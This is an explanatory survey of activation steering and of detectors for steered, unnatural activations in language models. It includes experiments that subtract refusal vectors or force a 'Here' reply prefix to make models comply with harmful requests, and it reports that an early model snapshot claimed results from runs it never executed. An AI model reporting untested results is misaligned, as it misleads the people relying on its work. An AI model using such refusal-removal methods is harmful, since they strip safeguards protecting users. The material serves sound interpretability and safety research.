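# Detecting when activation steering pushes a model off its natural activation manifold

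## Activations, steering vectors and the three questions a detector can answer

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves while it runs. An operator adds a chosen vector (a list of numbers) to the model's activations, the numbers it computes partway through processing a text, and the model continues from the altered values. The prompt and the model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same. Researchers have used steering to make models refuse dangerous requests, to reduce flattery, and to make a model under test behave as it would in ordinary use. However, steering can produce activations that ordinary text never would, and the later parts of the model were not trained to handle them. Researchers are therefore interested in detectors, which are calculations that flag an internal state as outside the model's normal range.

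### Layers and the residual stream

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a probability for each possible next token. A transformer has a stack of layers, often several dozen, and carries a vector, typically of several thousand numbers, through the stack at every token position. Each layer computes an update from the current vectors, adds it to them and passes the result to the next layer. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The model predicts the next token from the residual stream, and *VIAS* (2026), a paper on steering models towards several values at once, points out that editing the stream therefore changes the output.

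An activation is the value of the stream at one layer and one token position. An edit to the activation at layer 13 affects every later layer at that position. It also affects later positions, because each layer's attention mechanism draws information from earlier tokens.

A model normally adds vectors to its own stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe how a single neuron in the part of a layer that handles each position separately adds one fixed vector to the stream, multiplied by how strongly the neuron fires. They interpret a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on. After an outside edit, however, the total may be a combination of contributions that no text would have produced.

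### The steering rule

The most common form of steering fits on one line:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation the model computed, v is the steering vector, α is the steering strength and h′ is the activation the next layer receives. Under the convention in *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026), a positive α pushes the model towards the target behaviour and a negative α pushes it away. The operator also chooses the layer and token positions at which to add the vector. According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), an early method, Activation Addition, added the vector at one token position, while its successor, Contrastive Activation Addition, adds it at every position as the model generates its answer.

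The vector usually comes from a comparison. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, start from multiple-choice questions in which one answer displays a behaviour, such as sycophancy, and the other displays its opposite. They write each question out twice, once with the letter of the sycophantic answer at the end and once with the other letter. They run both versions through the model, record the activation at the answer letter, and subtract the second from the first. Averaging over N such pairs gives

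v = (1/N) · Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

where aᵢ⁺ is the activation for the version of question i that displays the behaviour and aᵢ⁻ the activation for its twin. The topic and wording of a question appear in both versions and largely cancel. The letter itself also leaves a trace in the activation, and that trace cancels only if the sycophantic answer is (A) about as often as it is (B). The pairing is a convenience. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) writes the same recipe for two separate sets of prompts, as the mean activation of one set minus the mean activation of the other, and for paired data the two formulas give the same vector. Most papers call it the difference of means.

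Panickssery and colleagues illustrate the effect with a user who proposes to eat nothing but dessert. Adding the sycophancy vector at strength 2 produces a reply that calls this a great idea, while adding it at strength −2 produces one that declines to recommend the diet and mentions sugar, calories and fat.

Steering moves an activation by |α| times the length of v, so a strength of 2 means little without the length of v. Panickssery and colleagues multiply the averaged difference by α without rescaling it first. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 uses a different scale, where a strength of 1.0 corresponds to the average length of an activation in the model's middle layer, and the company steered at 0.01 on that scale. Readers cannot directly compare strengths on these two scales, or most other strengths in the literature.

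The same displacement can also affect the output differently, depending on the activation it is added to and on what the remaining layers compute from the sum (*Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*, 2026). In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) constructed a single vector that steers for four different tasks at four different strengths, which challenges the widespread assumption that concepts correspond to directions in activation space. "The sycophancy vector" is therefore named for the prompts someone compared to produce it, and it may also carry other things besides sycophancy.

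### What people steer for

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) named and set out the wider programme that steering belongs to. The programme consists of reading, which means finding directions in a model's activations that track a concept such as truthfulness, and control, which means altering the activations to change what the model does. The additive rule is the simplest of the paper's control operations.

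Four uses matter most for safety. Operators add a refusal vector so that a model turns down malicious requests. *AlphaSteer* (2025) warns that adding this vector to every input also makes the model refuse harmless requests, and proposes one that shrinks almost to zero on benign prompts. Zou and colleagues steer along an honesty direction to make a model's statements match what it internally represents as true. Subtracting a vector suppresses an unwanted trait, as with sycophancy above. Evaluators also steer the models they test. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* (Hua, Qin and colleagues, 2026) adds a vector that suppresses a model's recognition that it is being evaluated, so that its behavior in the test resembles how it behaves in real use.

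An unnatural state would weaken an argument most in testing, where the evaluator studies a steered model to learn about an unsteered one. If steering pushes the model into a state it would never reach in use, some of the behaviour the evaluator sees may come from the steering itself. To guard against this in its tests of Mythos 5, Anthropic steered with five control vectors as well as the vectors related to evaluation awareness. The control vectors came from pairs of sentences unrelated to safety, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about the train leaving. If the control vectors also shift behaviour, the evaluator cannot attribute the whole effect of the other vectors to evaluation awareness.

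### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Strong steering can reduce a model's output to gibberish. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (Hao, Panda and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to hidden states that are out of distribution, meaning unlike the ones the model ordinarily computes. Out-of-distribution detection, a general machine learning approach to such cases, tests whether a new item resembles a reference collection.

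A detector of this kind has two parts, a score and a threshold. The score is a function that turns an activation into one number, which is higher for stranger activations. A crude example is the distance from the average activation over some body of ordinary text. The detector flags any activation that scores above the threshold. We measure its performance by the true positive rate, which is the share of bad cases it flags, and the false positive rate, which is the share of acceptable cases it flags.

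Suppose a researcher has nine runs of a model and knows which are bad. A detector gives the four bad runs scores of 3, 5, 8 and 9, and the five acceptable ones scores of 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7. A threshold of 4.5 catches three of the four bad runs, a true positive rate of 75%, but it also flags two of the five acceptable ones, a false positive rate of 40%. Raising the threshold to 7.5 removes both false alarms, but the detector then misses half the bad runs. No threshold separates the groups completely, because their scores overlap.

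Choosing a detector's threshold means weighing missed detections against false alarms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a similar choice for the classifiers that block misuse of a model for cyberattacks. Because the new model had stronger cyber capabilities, the company chose a wider safety margin and accepted that the classifiers would still block some benign requests.

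Researchers often use the AUROC to compare scores without choosing a threshold. The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic". As the threshold moves, the share of bad cases caught and the share of false alarms rise or fall together, and the AUROC is the area under the curve that the two trace out. It equals the chance that a random bad case scores higher than a random acceptable one, with ties counting half. The nine runs make twenty pairs of one bad and one acceptable run, and the bad run scores higher in fifteen of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. Perfect separation gives 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Anthropic used the AUROC this way in its work on evaluation awareness in Mythos 5, to measure how often a random conversation from a given test scenario would outscore a random transcript from real internal use.

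A detector can have a good AUROC and still perform poorly at the threshold an operator needs. A monitor that checks millions of activations a day needs a very low false positive rate, but AUROC averages performance over all false positive rates, including those too high to use in practice.

### Edited, unnatural, unreliable

All of these rates depend on first sorting the cases into bad and acceptable. For steering, the cases can be sorted by any of three different questions. Did someone edit the activation? Is the resulting state unnatural, meaning unlike what ordinary text produces (there are competing precise definitions)? Is the resulting behaviour unreliable, so that a user or an evaluator would make mistakes by relying on it?

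An operator who applies steering already knows about the edit and doesn't need a detector, but other people may not know. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced that in a narrow set of cases it would steer the model, without telling the user, to keep it from helping develop frontier AI models. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: The System Card*, a review on LessWrong, the company dropped the hidden version within 48 hours of a hostile reaction and now switches visibly to another model. Customers who might be steered without being told had good reason to ask about edits, though customers of a commercial model rarely have access to its activations.

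It is not always clear what counts as an edit. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examines a case in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra rewrote some of the weights of a small Qwen model to improve its mathematics. The paper shows that the rewrite is equivalent to steering activations along a fixed direction, by an amount that depends linearly on the current activation. Once the new weights are in place, nothing outside the model changes its activations as it runs, so whether they count as edited depends on which version of the model one takes as the original.

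An edited activation can be entirely natural. Suppose two prompts differ only in their last token, and v is the positive prompt's activation at that token minus the negative prompt's. Adding v at strength 1 to the negative prompt's activation there gives a⁻ + (a⁺ − a⁻) = a⁺, exactly the activation that the positive prompt produces in the unedited model, and the next-token prediction is also the same. A vector averaged over many pairs guarantees only that the mean of the negative group moves onto the mean of the positive group, and any one activation may land where no prompt would have put it. Conversely, a page of random characters can produce activations in an unedited model that are far from those that English prose produces.

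Whether a model has been edited also doesn't determine whether it behaves reliably. The model that talked its user out of the dessert diet gave sound advice while running with an edit. Unedited models also fail. In one coding session that Anthropic describes, an early snapshot of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that one version won decisively in its runs. It had no tools for executing code, so it had not run any of them.

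A detector would have to rely on the link between unnatural states and unreliable behaviour, which can also fail in both directions. Suppose the later layers of a simplified network all multiply one particular direction by zero. An operator could push the activation any distance along that direction, far outside anything text produces, without changing the output. (Real transformers only approximate this, since they rescale each activation by its overall size before a layer uses it.) Behaviour can also go wrong while the activation stays in a natural region. If an operator adds a refusal vector while the model processes a request for a bread recipe, the activation may move into a region that harmful requests often reach. The later layers then process it as usual, and the model refuses the request.

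These gaps make it easy to misread a detector's results. Suppose every steered run scores 10, every unsteered run scores 1, and half of the steered runs give sound answers. The score has an AUROC of 1 for detecting edits. But the operator cares about the steered runs, and those all score 10, so the score's AUROC for telling the unreliable ones from the sound ones is 0.5.

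## What it means for an activation to be natural

An activation can be natural in four senses. An edit can make it unnatural in some senses but not others, so a detector built for one may miss departures from the rest. For example, the activation an unedited model computes at layer 13 on the last token of a request for a bread recipe is in the reachable set, which contains every vector that some prompt produces in that model. It probably also lies in the typical region for a stated body of text, such as a million web pages. This region is the part of activation space that contains nearly all activations from that text. The activation may lie near an activation manifold, a lower-dimensional and possibly curved surface around which many researchers think natural activations gather. It is also natural in context, because it fits that point in the request.

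### Why steering almost never lands on a reachable activation

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, with probability one, no prompt could have produced the state of a steered model. They were motivated by safety testing, where researchers often steer a model past its refusals and treat the result as evidence that a user could do the same with a prompt.

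The proof rests partly on counting. A model has a finite vocabulary (about 128,000 tokens in Llama 3.1) and a finite context window, so it can receive only finitely many prompts. Without a length limit, the prompts would still be countable, meaning they could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each prompt yields one activation per layer and token position. The reachable activations at a given layer are therefore scattered points in a continuous space of several thousand dimensions, and nearly all of that space is empty.

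The emptiness arises because text is discrete. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) studies networks whose inputs can be any list of real numbers, and shows that many of their standard building blocks are almost always surjective, meaning that every possible output has some input that produces it. Soft prompts are closer to that setting because they are freely chosen input vectors that need not match any token. Mishra and colleagues exclude soft prompts from their result.

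The rest of the machinery comes from *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025), which proves that two different prompts almost surely give different activations. The method is to hold two prompts s and s′ fixed and treat the gap between their activations as a function of the model's weights Θ:

h(Θ) = ‖r(s; Θ) − r(s′; Θ)‖²

Here r(s; Θ) is the activation that prompt s produces at its last token. If the network uses only sufficiently smooth functions, such as the common GELU, then h is real-analytic, which means that near every point it equals its own Taylor series. A real-analytic function that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of zero volume. To show that the weights at which the two prompts collide have zero volume, it is therefore enough to find one setting of the weights that gives the prompts different activations, and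 Nikolaou and colleagues construct one. A random initialisation then avoids a collision with probability one, and this remains true after any finite number of gradient descent steps.

Mishra and colleagues replace one of the two natural activations with a steered one:

g(Θ) = ‖r′ₖ − (rᵢ + αv)‖²

where rᵢ is the activation at position i of the steered prompt and r′ₖ is the activation at position k of a candidate prompt. If g is not zero everywhere, the steered activation almost surely differs from the candidate's.

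They start with a vector drawn at random from a continuous distribution. The result is unsurprising in this case because a random displacement has probability zero of landing exactly on one of countably many points. But real steering vectors are not random. A difference of means is computed from the model's own activations and changes with the weights, so the steered activation could in principle always match the activation of some other prompt. Their second theorem rules this out. The vector is a finite sum of real-analytic functions of the weights, so g is still real-analytic, and they construct weights at which g is not zero.

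This theorem requires that each group have at least two prompts, that prompt lengths vary, and that no token position have the same token in every prompt in a group. Chat models violate the last condition as worded because their template starts every prompt with the same marker tokens. The proof uses this condition only to exclude specially arranged groups, so the flaw is probably in the wording, not the result.

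Requiring two prompts per group also excludes the previous section's example, where a vector made from a single pair of prompts moved one prompt's activation exactly onto the other's. The third theorem covers vectors of this kind. Suppose the operator chooses v so that the steered prompt's activation matches another prompt's at one position, then adds the same v at the next position. The match almost surely fails there, since it would require the two prompts' natural activations to differ by exactly the same vector at both positions.

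Each theorem shows that a match has zero probability for one pair of prompts. Because there are only countably many prompts, the probability that any prompt matches is also zero. "Almost surely" refers to the random draw of the initial weights. Someone could build a model by hand in which collisions occur, but Mishra and colleagues know of no working language model that has them.

### Searching for a matching prompt

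The theorems don't establish how far steered activations lie from reachable ones. To get a rough idea, Mishra and colleagues ran experiments on three small chat models, Llama 3.2 (about a billion weights), Gemma 3 (about a billion) and Qwen 2.5 (half a billion). They subtracted a refusal vector while the models processed ten harmful requests, and added an "evil" persona vector on ten questions such as how to get ahead quickly in a career.

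They then tried to invert the steered activations with SIPIT, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues that recovers a prompt from its activations. SIPIT tries vocabulary tokens at the first position until one produces the target activation. It then fixes that token and repeats the search at the next position.

SIPIT recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations in all three models. On steered activations, it failed at the first token of every prompt. When the researchers instead accepted the nearest token at each position, they usually recovered the original prompt, and the model gave its unsteered answer to the reconstruction. Steering moved the activations well away from where they started, but even stronger steering did not make them match the activations of other text.

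This search is narrow. It assumes the matching prompt is as long as the original, and a failure at the first token shows only that no single token produces the steered activation in the first position. A longer prompt might still produce it at a later position.

To try longer prompts, the researchers put up to 64 examples before the harmful request, each pairing a harmful question with an answer that the steered model had given. Enough such examples can make a model comply without steering. If they worked through the same internal mechanism as steering, adding more of them should have moved the activations closer to the steered ones. In Llama, the activations were closest to the steered ones with no examples and moved further away as examples were added, while the compliance rate rose at 32 and 64 examples. In the other two models, the distance grew slightly.

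Similar behaviour, then, does not require similar activations. The same paper also tested a cruder attack, which forces the reply to begin with the word "Here". This raised Llama-3.2-1B's compliance with 572 harmful prompts from 16% to 96%, judged by the absence of stock refusal phrases, while steering raised it to 98%. But a version of Llama-3-8B trained to withstand perturbations of its activations never complied under the "Here" attack, yet complied with 91% of the prompts under steering. So neither the success of steering nor the absence of a prompt that exactly matches its activations shows whether some prompt could produce the same behaviour.

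### Why exact reachability is too strict

Suppose an operator adds a random vector of length one millionth to an activation. In exact arithmetic, the result almost surely lies outside the reachable set, for the same reason that adding a strong refusal vector takes it outside. But the tiny edit should not meaningfully change the model's answer. A detector of exact reachability would flag both edits, so it could not help anyone decide which one to worry about.

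Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer, 0.129 in the middle layer and 0.620 in the last. The shift of one millionth is a thousand times smaller than the smallest of these gaps, and it equals the threshold the researchers used for a collision. They also proved that SIPIT tolerates any error smaller than half the gap between the activations of candidate tokens. Unless some gap is far smaller than the sample suggests, SIPIT would recover the original prompt from the shifted activations, even though those activations would be unreachable.

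The theorems also apply to exact real numbers, but computers store activations with limited precision. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.008. Adding one millionth to a component of size 1 doesn't change it, so a small enough edit can leave a natural activation exactly as it was. Injectivity also fails in this format for long prompts. An activation of 4,096 numbers holds 65,536 bits, but specifying a prompt of 4,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 67,900 bits. There are more such prompts than possible activations, so some prompts must share an activation.

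Collisions nevertheless seem to be rare in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues found none after rounding the weights of several models to 4 or 8 bits. Mishra and colleagues repeated their experiments on a 4-bit version of Llama, and its steered activations were again far from those of any token. They acknowledge that their theorems don't cover rounding.

It is more useful to ask whether a steered activation lies within some small distance ε of a reachable one, which Mishra and colleagues leave open. As ε grows, the share of edits that pass this test rises from almost none to almost all. A sensible value would reflect how much error the later layers can absorb, and *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) reports that they correct some perturbations.

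*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) avoids searching over all prompts by picking one natural target, the activations the model computes when an instruction in the prompt asks for the same behaviour. It reports the relative error between these and the steered activations. Methods that steer at every layer could come close to the prompted activations even when their steering vectors had little similarity to one another. The steering vector alone is therefore weak evidence of whether the steered activation is near a natural one.

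### The typical region of a stated text

Under the typical-region definition, an activation is natural if it lies where natural activations are common, even if it doesn't match one exactly. A researcher chooses a body of text, a layer and a share, say 99%, and marks out a region that contains that share of the activations. The region has volume, so it includes points that no input can produce. An activation shifted by one millionth stays inside unless it started at the very edge. *Why Steering Works* (2026) uses a related idea, modeling the loss of capability under steering as growing with distance from a typical region around a manifold.

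Whether an activation counts as natural depends on the text used to define the natural region. Activations on Python code may fall outside a region estimated from English novels, but a region estimated from both would include them. Describing an activation as "atypical" is therefore incomplete without specifying the text.

The shape of the region matters too, because many regions can contain 99% of the same activations. Consider vectors of 4,096 independent numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Their average is the zero vector, and the probability density is highest there. But the length of a random draw is the square root of a sum of 4,096 squares that average 1, so it is close to √4096 = 64, and over 99% of draws have a length between 62 and 66. A solid ball of radius 66 and a thin shell between radii 62 and 66 therefore each contain over 99% of draws,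 but only the ball contains the average. Real activations are much less regular, but fitting a region to them requires the same kind of choice.

### Fitting a curved manifold

A manifold is a set that looks flat up close, as a short stretch of a circle looks like a straight line. If natural activations lie along a curve, a straight steering path between two of them can pass through regions where no natural activations occur.

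In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues fitted such curves to activations from Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", along with similar questions about months, letters and ages, and recorded the activation at the last token in layer 28. They used principal component analysis to reduce each activation to the 64 directions along which the activations varied most. They then averaged the activations of all questions with the same answer and fitted a smooth curve (a cubic spline) through the averages. The days and months formed loops, with Monday next to both Sunday and Tuesday, while the letters and ages formed open curves.

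They fitted a separate curve to the model's outputs. For each answer, they averaged the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers, grouping all other tokens into a single "other" category. They then took the square root of each probability, so that ordinary distance became a standard measure of the difference between distributions, and fitted a spline again.

Distances along the activation curve closely tracked distances along the output curve, while straight-line distances between activations tracked them less well. This agreement between the curves is better evidence than the loop of weekdays, because the researchers fitted the curves separately. The loop proves little by itself, since a spline can pass through any seven points.

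They then steered from one answer's average activation, h₀, to another's, h₁, in 50 steps, with t running from 0 to 1. The two paths were

straight: (1 − t)h₀ + t·h₁

curved: s((1 − t)u₀ + t·u₁)

where u₀ and u₁ are the positions of the two answers along the spline and s turns a position into an activation. At each step they put the point on the path in place of the model's own activation and recorded the output probabilities, averaged over 16 prompts. On curved paths the probability moved through neighbouring answers in order, from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. On straight paths it jumped between answers that are not neighbours, and near the midpoint unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single answer.

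To put a number on this, Wurgaft and colleagues defined a naturalness energy:

E = ∫₀¹ d(γ(t), M) dt, where d(p, q) = −log Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ)

Here γ(t) is the output distribution at point t on the path, M is the output curve, and d(γ(t), M) is the distance from γ(t) to the nearest point on M. For two identical distributions the sum is 1 and the distance is 0. If the natural output puts all its probability on Wednesday and the steered output puts half on Wednesday and half on an unrelated token, the sum is √0.5, or about 0.71, and the distance is about 0.35. In practice, the energy is the sum of the distances at the 50 steps, and lower energy means more natural outputs.

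| Task | Correlation with output distances: along the curve | Correlation with output distances: straight line | Energy: curved path | Energy: straight path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The straight paths had on average 2.8 times the energy of the curved ones, but the two kinds of path differed in more than shape. On the curved paths, the researchers replaced only the 64 principal components and left the rest of the prompt's activation in place. On the straight paths, they replaced the whole activation, which also removed any other information it held about the prompt.

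In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) ran the same four tasks with both paths confined to the 64 components, and the difference between the paths nearly vanished. On the days task, the energy was 0.1014 for the straight path and 0.1011 for the curved one, and on months and ages the straight path did slightly better. But neither path steered the model much, since the target day had an average probability of about 5% at the end of a path between two days. Outputs that barely change will look natural whichever path is used.

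Replacing the whole activation does not always produce unnatural outputs either. Oozeer and colleagues' own method replaces all 4,096 numbers with points on a learned path, and its energy was only 0.0085 on days, although it did worse than both simpler paths on letters and ages. As a follow-up, they suggest replacing the whole activation along both the straight path and the spline, which would help separate the effect of curvature from the effect of lost context.

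Two further results favour curved paths. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) steered a model's estimate of the mean of a distribution. Steering in a straight line took the model's predictions far from any distribution with the intended spread, while steering along a fitted spline kept them much closer. Wurgaft and colleagues also trained a small network to predict video frames of a car climbing out of a valley. Midway along a straight path, the network's frames showed a car that was blurred or in an ambiguous place, whereas along the curved path the car moved smoothly up the hill.

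The energy is also a measure of outputs, so it does not directly measure whether an activation is natural. Because it uses the nearest point anywhere on the output curve, it is close to zero when a model answers "Friday" in its usual way, even if the right answer is Wednesday.

It is unclear how far the idea of a manifold extends beyond such tasks. Oozeer and colleagues claim that a low-dimensional approximation is useful, but expressly do not claim that a true smooth manifold exists. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) reports statistical tests that reject the hypothesis at many tokens in models including Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. These tests concern the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input, and activations in later layers may behave differently. Days and ages also have a known order, which researchers can use to draw the curve. Wurgaft and colleagues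 leave refusal and sycophancy, which operators steer for in practice, to future work.

### Context and three hard cases

Whether an activation is natural in context depends on how much of the context is held fixed. Apart from rounding effects, a model computes exactly one activation at a given layer and position of a given text, so if the whole text up to and including the current token is fixed, any edit, however small, is unnatural. A useful definition has to fix only part of the context. One option is to fix the earlier tokens and let the current one vary, which gives one natural activation for each token in the vocabulary. SIPIT searches these candidates. Another option is to compare the activation with those from similar texts, such as other requests for recipes. By that standard, a recipe request whose activation sits among those of harmful requests is unnatural, even if that activation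 falls within the typical region of all web text.

The four notions give different answers on the following cases.

| Case | In the reachable set? | In the typical region of English prose? | Near a fitted manifold? | Natural in context? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rare but real prompt | Yes | Often not | Often not | Yes |
| The average of all activations | Almost certainly not | Depends on the region's shape | Not if the manifold is a loop | No |
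| A natural activation moved into another text | Yes | Usually | Usually | No |

The page of random characters from the previous section is a real prompt, so its activations are reachable and fit their context. In one SIPIT test, Nikolaou and colleagues made a tenth of the prompts from random tokens, and the algorithm recovered these as exactly as it recovered sentences. But a detector based on the typical region of English prose, or on a curve fitted to weekdays, would probably raise a false alarm on such a page unless its reference text included similar prompts.

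The average of all activations can be unnatural, even though it gets the best possible value on the crude score from the previous section, distance from the average. If the activations form a loop, as those for the days of the week do, the average sits in the empty middle. It also holds no information about the text the model is reading, so later layers would receive the same vector for a recipe and a legal contract.

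If the activation at the last token of a request for bomb-making instructions is copied unchanged to the last token of the recipe request, the inserted vector is natural on its own, because a prompt produced it. But by the injectivity result, a last-token activation almost surely identifies its entire prompt, so no prompt produces this vector together with the recipe request's earlier activations. The exception is when the two prompts differ only in their last token, since their earlier activations are then the same. A score computed from a single activation cannot detect the mismatch. It would also need the text or the activations at neighbouring positions.

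## What it means for a steered model to be unreliable

An unnatural activation matters to an operator mainly if it makes the model behave badly, and a steered model can behave badly in several ways. Suppose a company adds a refusal vector to make its cooking assistant turn down dangerous requests. The assistant may become incoherent, for example by repeating one phrase until the reply reaches its length limit. It may stay fluent but lose some capability, such as converting units correctly. Steering may also change behaviour the company didn't mean to change, such as by making the assistant refuse to explain how to sharpen a knife. On some requests, the vector may have no effect, or it may have the opposite of the intended effect and make the assistant help with something dangerous that it would have refused without steering.

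Anyone can recognise incoherent text by reading it. Lost capability, side effects and reversed effects usually show up only when someone compares the steered model with the unsteered one. For reversed effects the comparison has to go request by request, because an average can improve while many individual cases get worse. (A model can also give the desired answer through the wrong internal mechanism, which a later section covers.)

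### Separating the desired effect from the damage

*Why Steering Works* separately measures the effect an operator wants and the damage steering causes. It calls the model's tendency towards a concept "preference" and its ability to give a coherent, relevant answer "utility". If a user asks for a short restaurant review, a glowing one and a scathing one have equal utility and differ only in preference. A string of disconnected words has low utility even if it includes "wonderful", and so does a readable but off-topic answer.

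For each request, the researchers take one answer that expresses the concept, A⁺, and a matching one that expresses its opposite, A⁻. They compute the probability that the model gives each answer, P(A⁺) and P(A⁻), by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. They then assume that each probability splits into two factors:

P(A⁺) = U · C and P(A⁻) = U · (1 − C)

where U is the probability that the model does the task properly and C is the probability that it leans towards the concept. Dividing P(A⁺) by P(A⁻) removes U, and adding them removes C. This gives two scores:

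preference = log [P(A⁺) / P(A⁻)]

utility = log [S / (1 − S)], where S = P(A⁺) + P(A⁻)

Suppose an unsteered model gives the glowing review a probability of 6% and the scathing one 2%. Its preference is log 3, or about 1.1, and its utility is log(0.08/0.92), or about −2.4. After steering, the probabilities are 0.9% and 0.1%, so preference has doubled to 2.2 and utility has fallen to −4.6. Steering has made the glowing review more likely relative to the scathing one, but less likely overall.

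Utility in this sense covers only the two chosen answers, so it also falls when a steered model writes an equally good review in different words. A lower score may therefore reflect a change of style, incoherence or lost capability. The split into preference and utility also assumes that the two are independent, which is doubtful for a concept like refusal, where expressing the concept means not doing the task.

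The researchers tracked both scores in Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct as they varied the steering strength. They used questions about psychopathic tendencies, questions about power-seeking, and ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering. In general, preference rose in a nearly straight line at small strengths, then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength, fell as steering grew stronger in either direction, and eventually levelled off too. The curves looked much the same when the researchers scaled a small change to the model's weights instead of a steering vector.

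### Does distance from the manifold cause the decline?

*Why Steering Works* explains these curves by distance from the activation manifold. It assumes that the activations lie on or near a manifold for inputs the model handles well, and that later layers decode an activation less reliably the further it is from there. Each activation gets a validity between 0 and 1 that never rises with distance. The paper further assumes that average validity falls as steering gets stronger, and for positive strengths it uses the formula

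D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)² / L)^(−p)

Here α₀ is the strength at which the steered activation meets the manifold, L sets how far past that point it can go before validity drops much, and p sets how steep the drop is. Negative strengths have their own values of these three numbers. The two scores are then

preference = (kα + c) · D(α) + b

utility = c′ · D(α) + b′

where k measures how well the steering vector lines up with the concept, and the other letters are constants. The steering strength appears in the utility formula only through D. This is because the paper takes the steering vector to be roughly perpendicular to the direction that governs utility, so that steering can lower utility only by lowering validity.

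For example, with α₀ = 0, L = 4 and p = 1, validity is 0.8 at strength 1, 0.5 at strength 2 and 0.2 at strength 4. If k is 1 and the other constants are zero, preference at those strengths is 0.8, 1.0 and 0.8. Stronger steering raises preference at first, but then the loss of validity outweighs the gain.

The formulas fit the measurements closely, accounting for between 95% and 99% of the variance for difference-of-means vectors in every combination of model, task and score. The fit was weaker for some of the other methods, with a low of 83%. The researchers also fitted the curves to held-out questions, where most results were again above 95% but one was only 70%. They used new values for the constants, so this did not test whether a curve fitted to one set of questions predicts the results on another.

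Good fits are weak evidence that distance from the manifold causes the decline, because the paper infers that distance from the same curves it is supposed to explain instead of measuring it. The formulas are also flexible, with eight adjustable parameters for utility and nine for preference. In the example above, changing p from 1 to ½ makes preference climb towards 2 and stay there instead of falling back. The constant α₀ also lets the formulas fit results that seem to contradict the explanation. In some runs a little steering raised utility, and the paper suggests that the unsteered activation may not have been exactly on the manifold. Any cause that makes damage grow smoothly with steering strength would produce similar curves.

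A stronger test would measure the distance from natural activations independently and compare edits of equal strength that end up at different distances. If distance causes the damage, it should predict the damage better than strength does.

### How answers break down as steering gets stronger

In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) provide part of such a comparison by steering with different vectors rescaled to the same length. They used two chat models of about eight billion weights each, Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1. They computed refusal vectors as the difference of means between 128 requests paired with refusals and 128 paired with helpful answers. They added each vector at layer 16, at the last token of the prompt and at every token of the answer. Another language model judged the answers.

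The table shows the effect of subtracting one such vector from Tülu 3's activations on 100 harmful requests. The subtraction was meant to make the model comply. Without steering, it complied with 3% of the requests. "Degenerate" answers are repetitive or incoherent.

| Steering strength | Refusal vector: complied | Refusal vector: degenerate | Random direction: complied | Random direction: degenerate |
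|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| 4 | 39% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| 6 | 80% | 1% | 4% | 0% |
| 8 | 88% | 18% | 4% | 0% |
| 10 | 77% | 78% | 5% | 0% |
| 12 | 33% | 100% | 5% | 34% |

An answer can count as both compliant and degenerate, for instance if it begins to help and then gets stuck in a loop. At strength 10, at least 55 of the 100 answers were both. The useful range of strengths is narrow. At strength 6 the vector changed most answers and made almost none degenerate, but at strength 10 it made most of them degenerate.

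Shifts of equal length did very different amounts of damage. At strength 10, a random vector moved the activation exactly as far as the refusal vector did, but none of the answers degenerated. A third vector, which Bodin and colleagues built from the answer letters of multiple-choice questions about refusal, did worse than either. Panickssery and colleagues had used the same method for sycophancy. This vector never brought compliance above 4% in the table, but it made 69% of answers degenerate at strength 8 and all of them at strength 10. So the length of the shift alone does not explain the breakdown, and if distance from natural activations does, that distance must depend on direction.

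The steering strength that worked also varied between requests. Across two benchmarks of harmful requests, Tülu 3 gave a coherent, compliant reply at one strength or another to 99% of the requests it did not already answer, but no single strength in the table achieved that. An operator who must use one strength for all requests will leave some replies unchanged and make others incoherent.

Adding the refusal vector showed that steering can badly distort a model's behavior well before its text degenerates. At strength 4, Tülu 3 refused 56% of a set of ordinary instructions, compared with 1% without steering, and none of its answers were degenerate. It also refused 97% of a set of safe questions that sound dangerous, up from 16%. The researchers wanted these refusals because they were testing how far the vector could move the model. For the cooking company, the refusals would be a serious side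 effect that a check for gibberish would miss.

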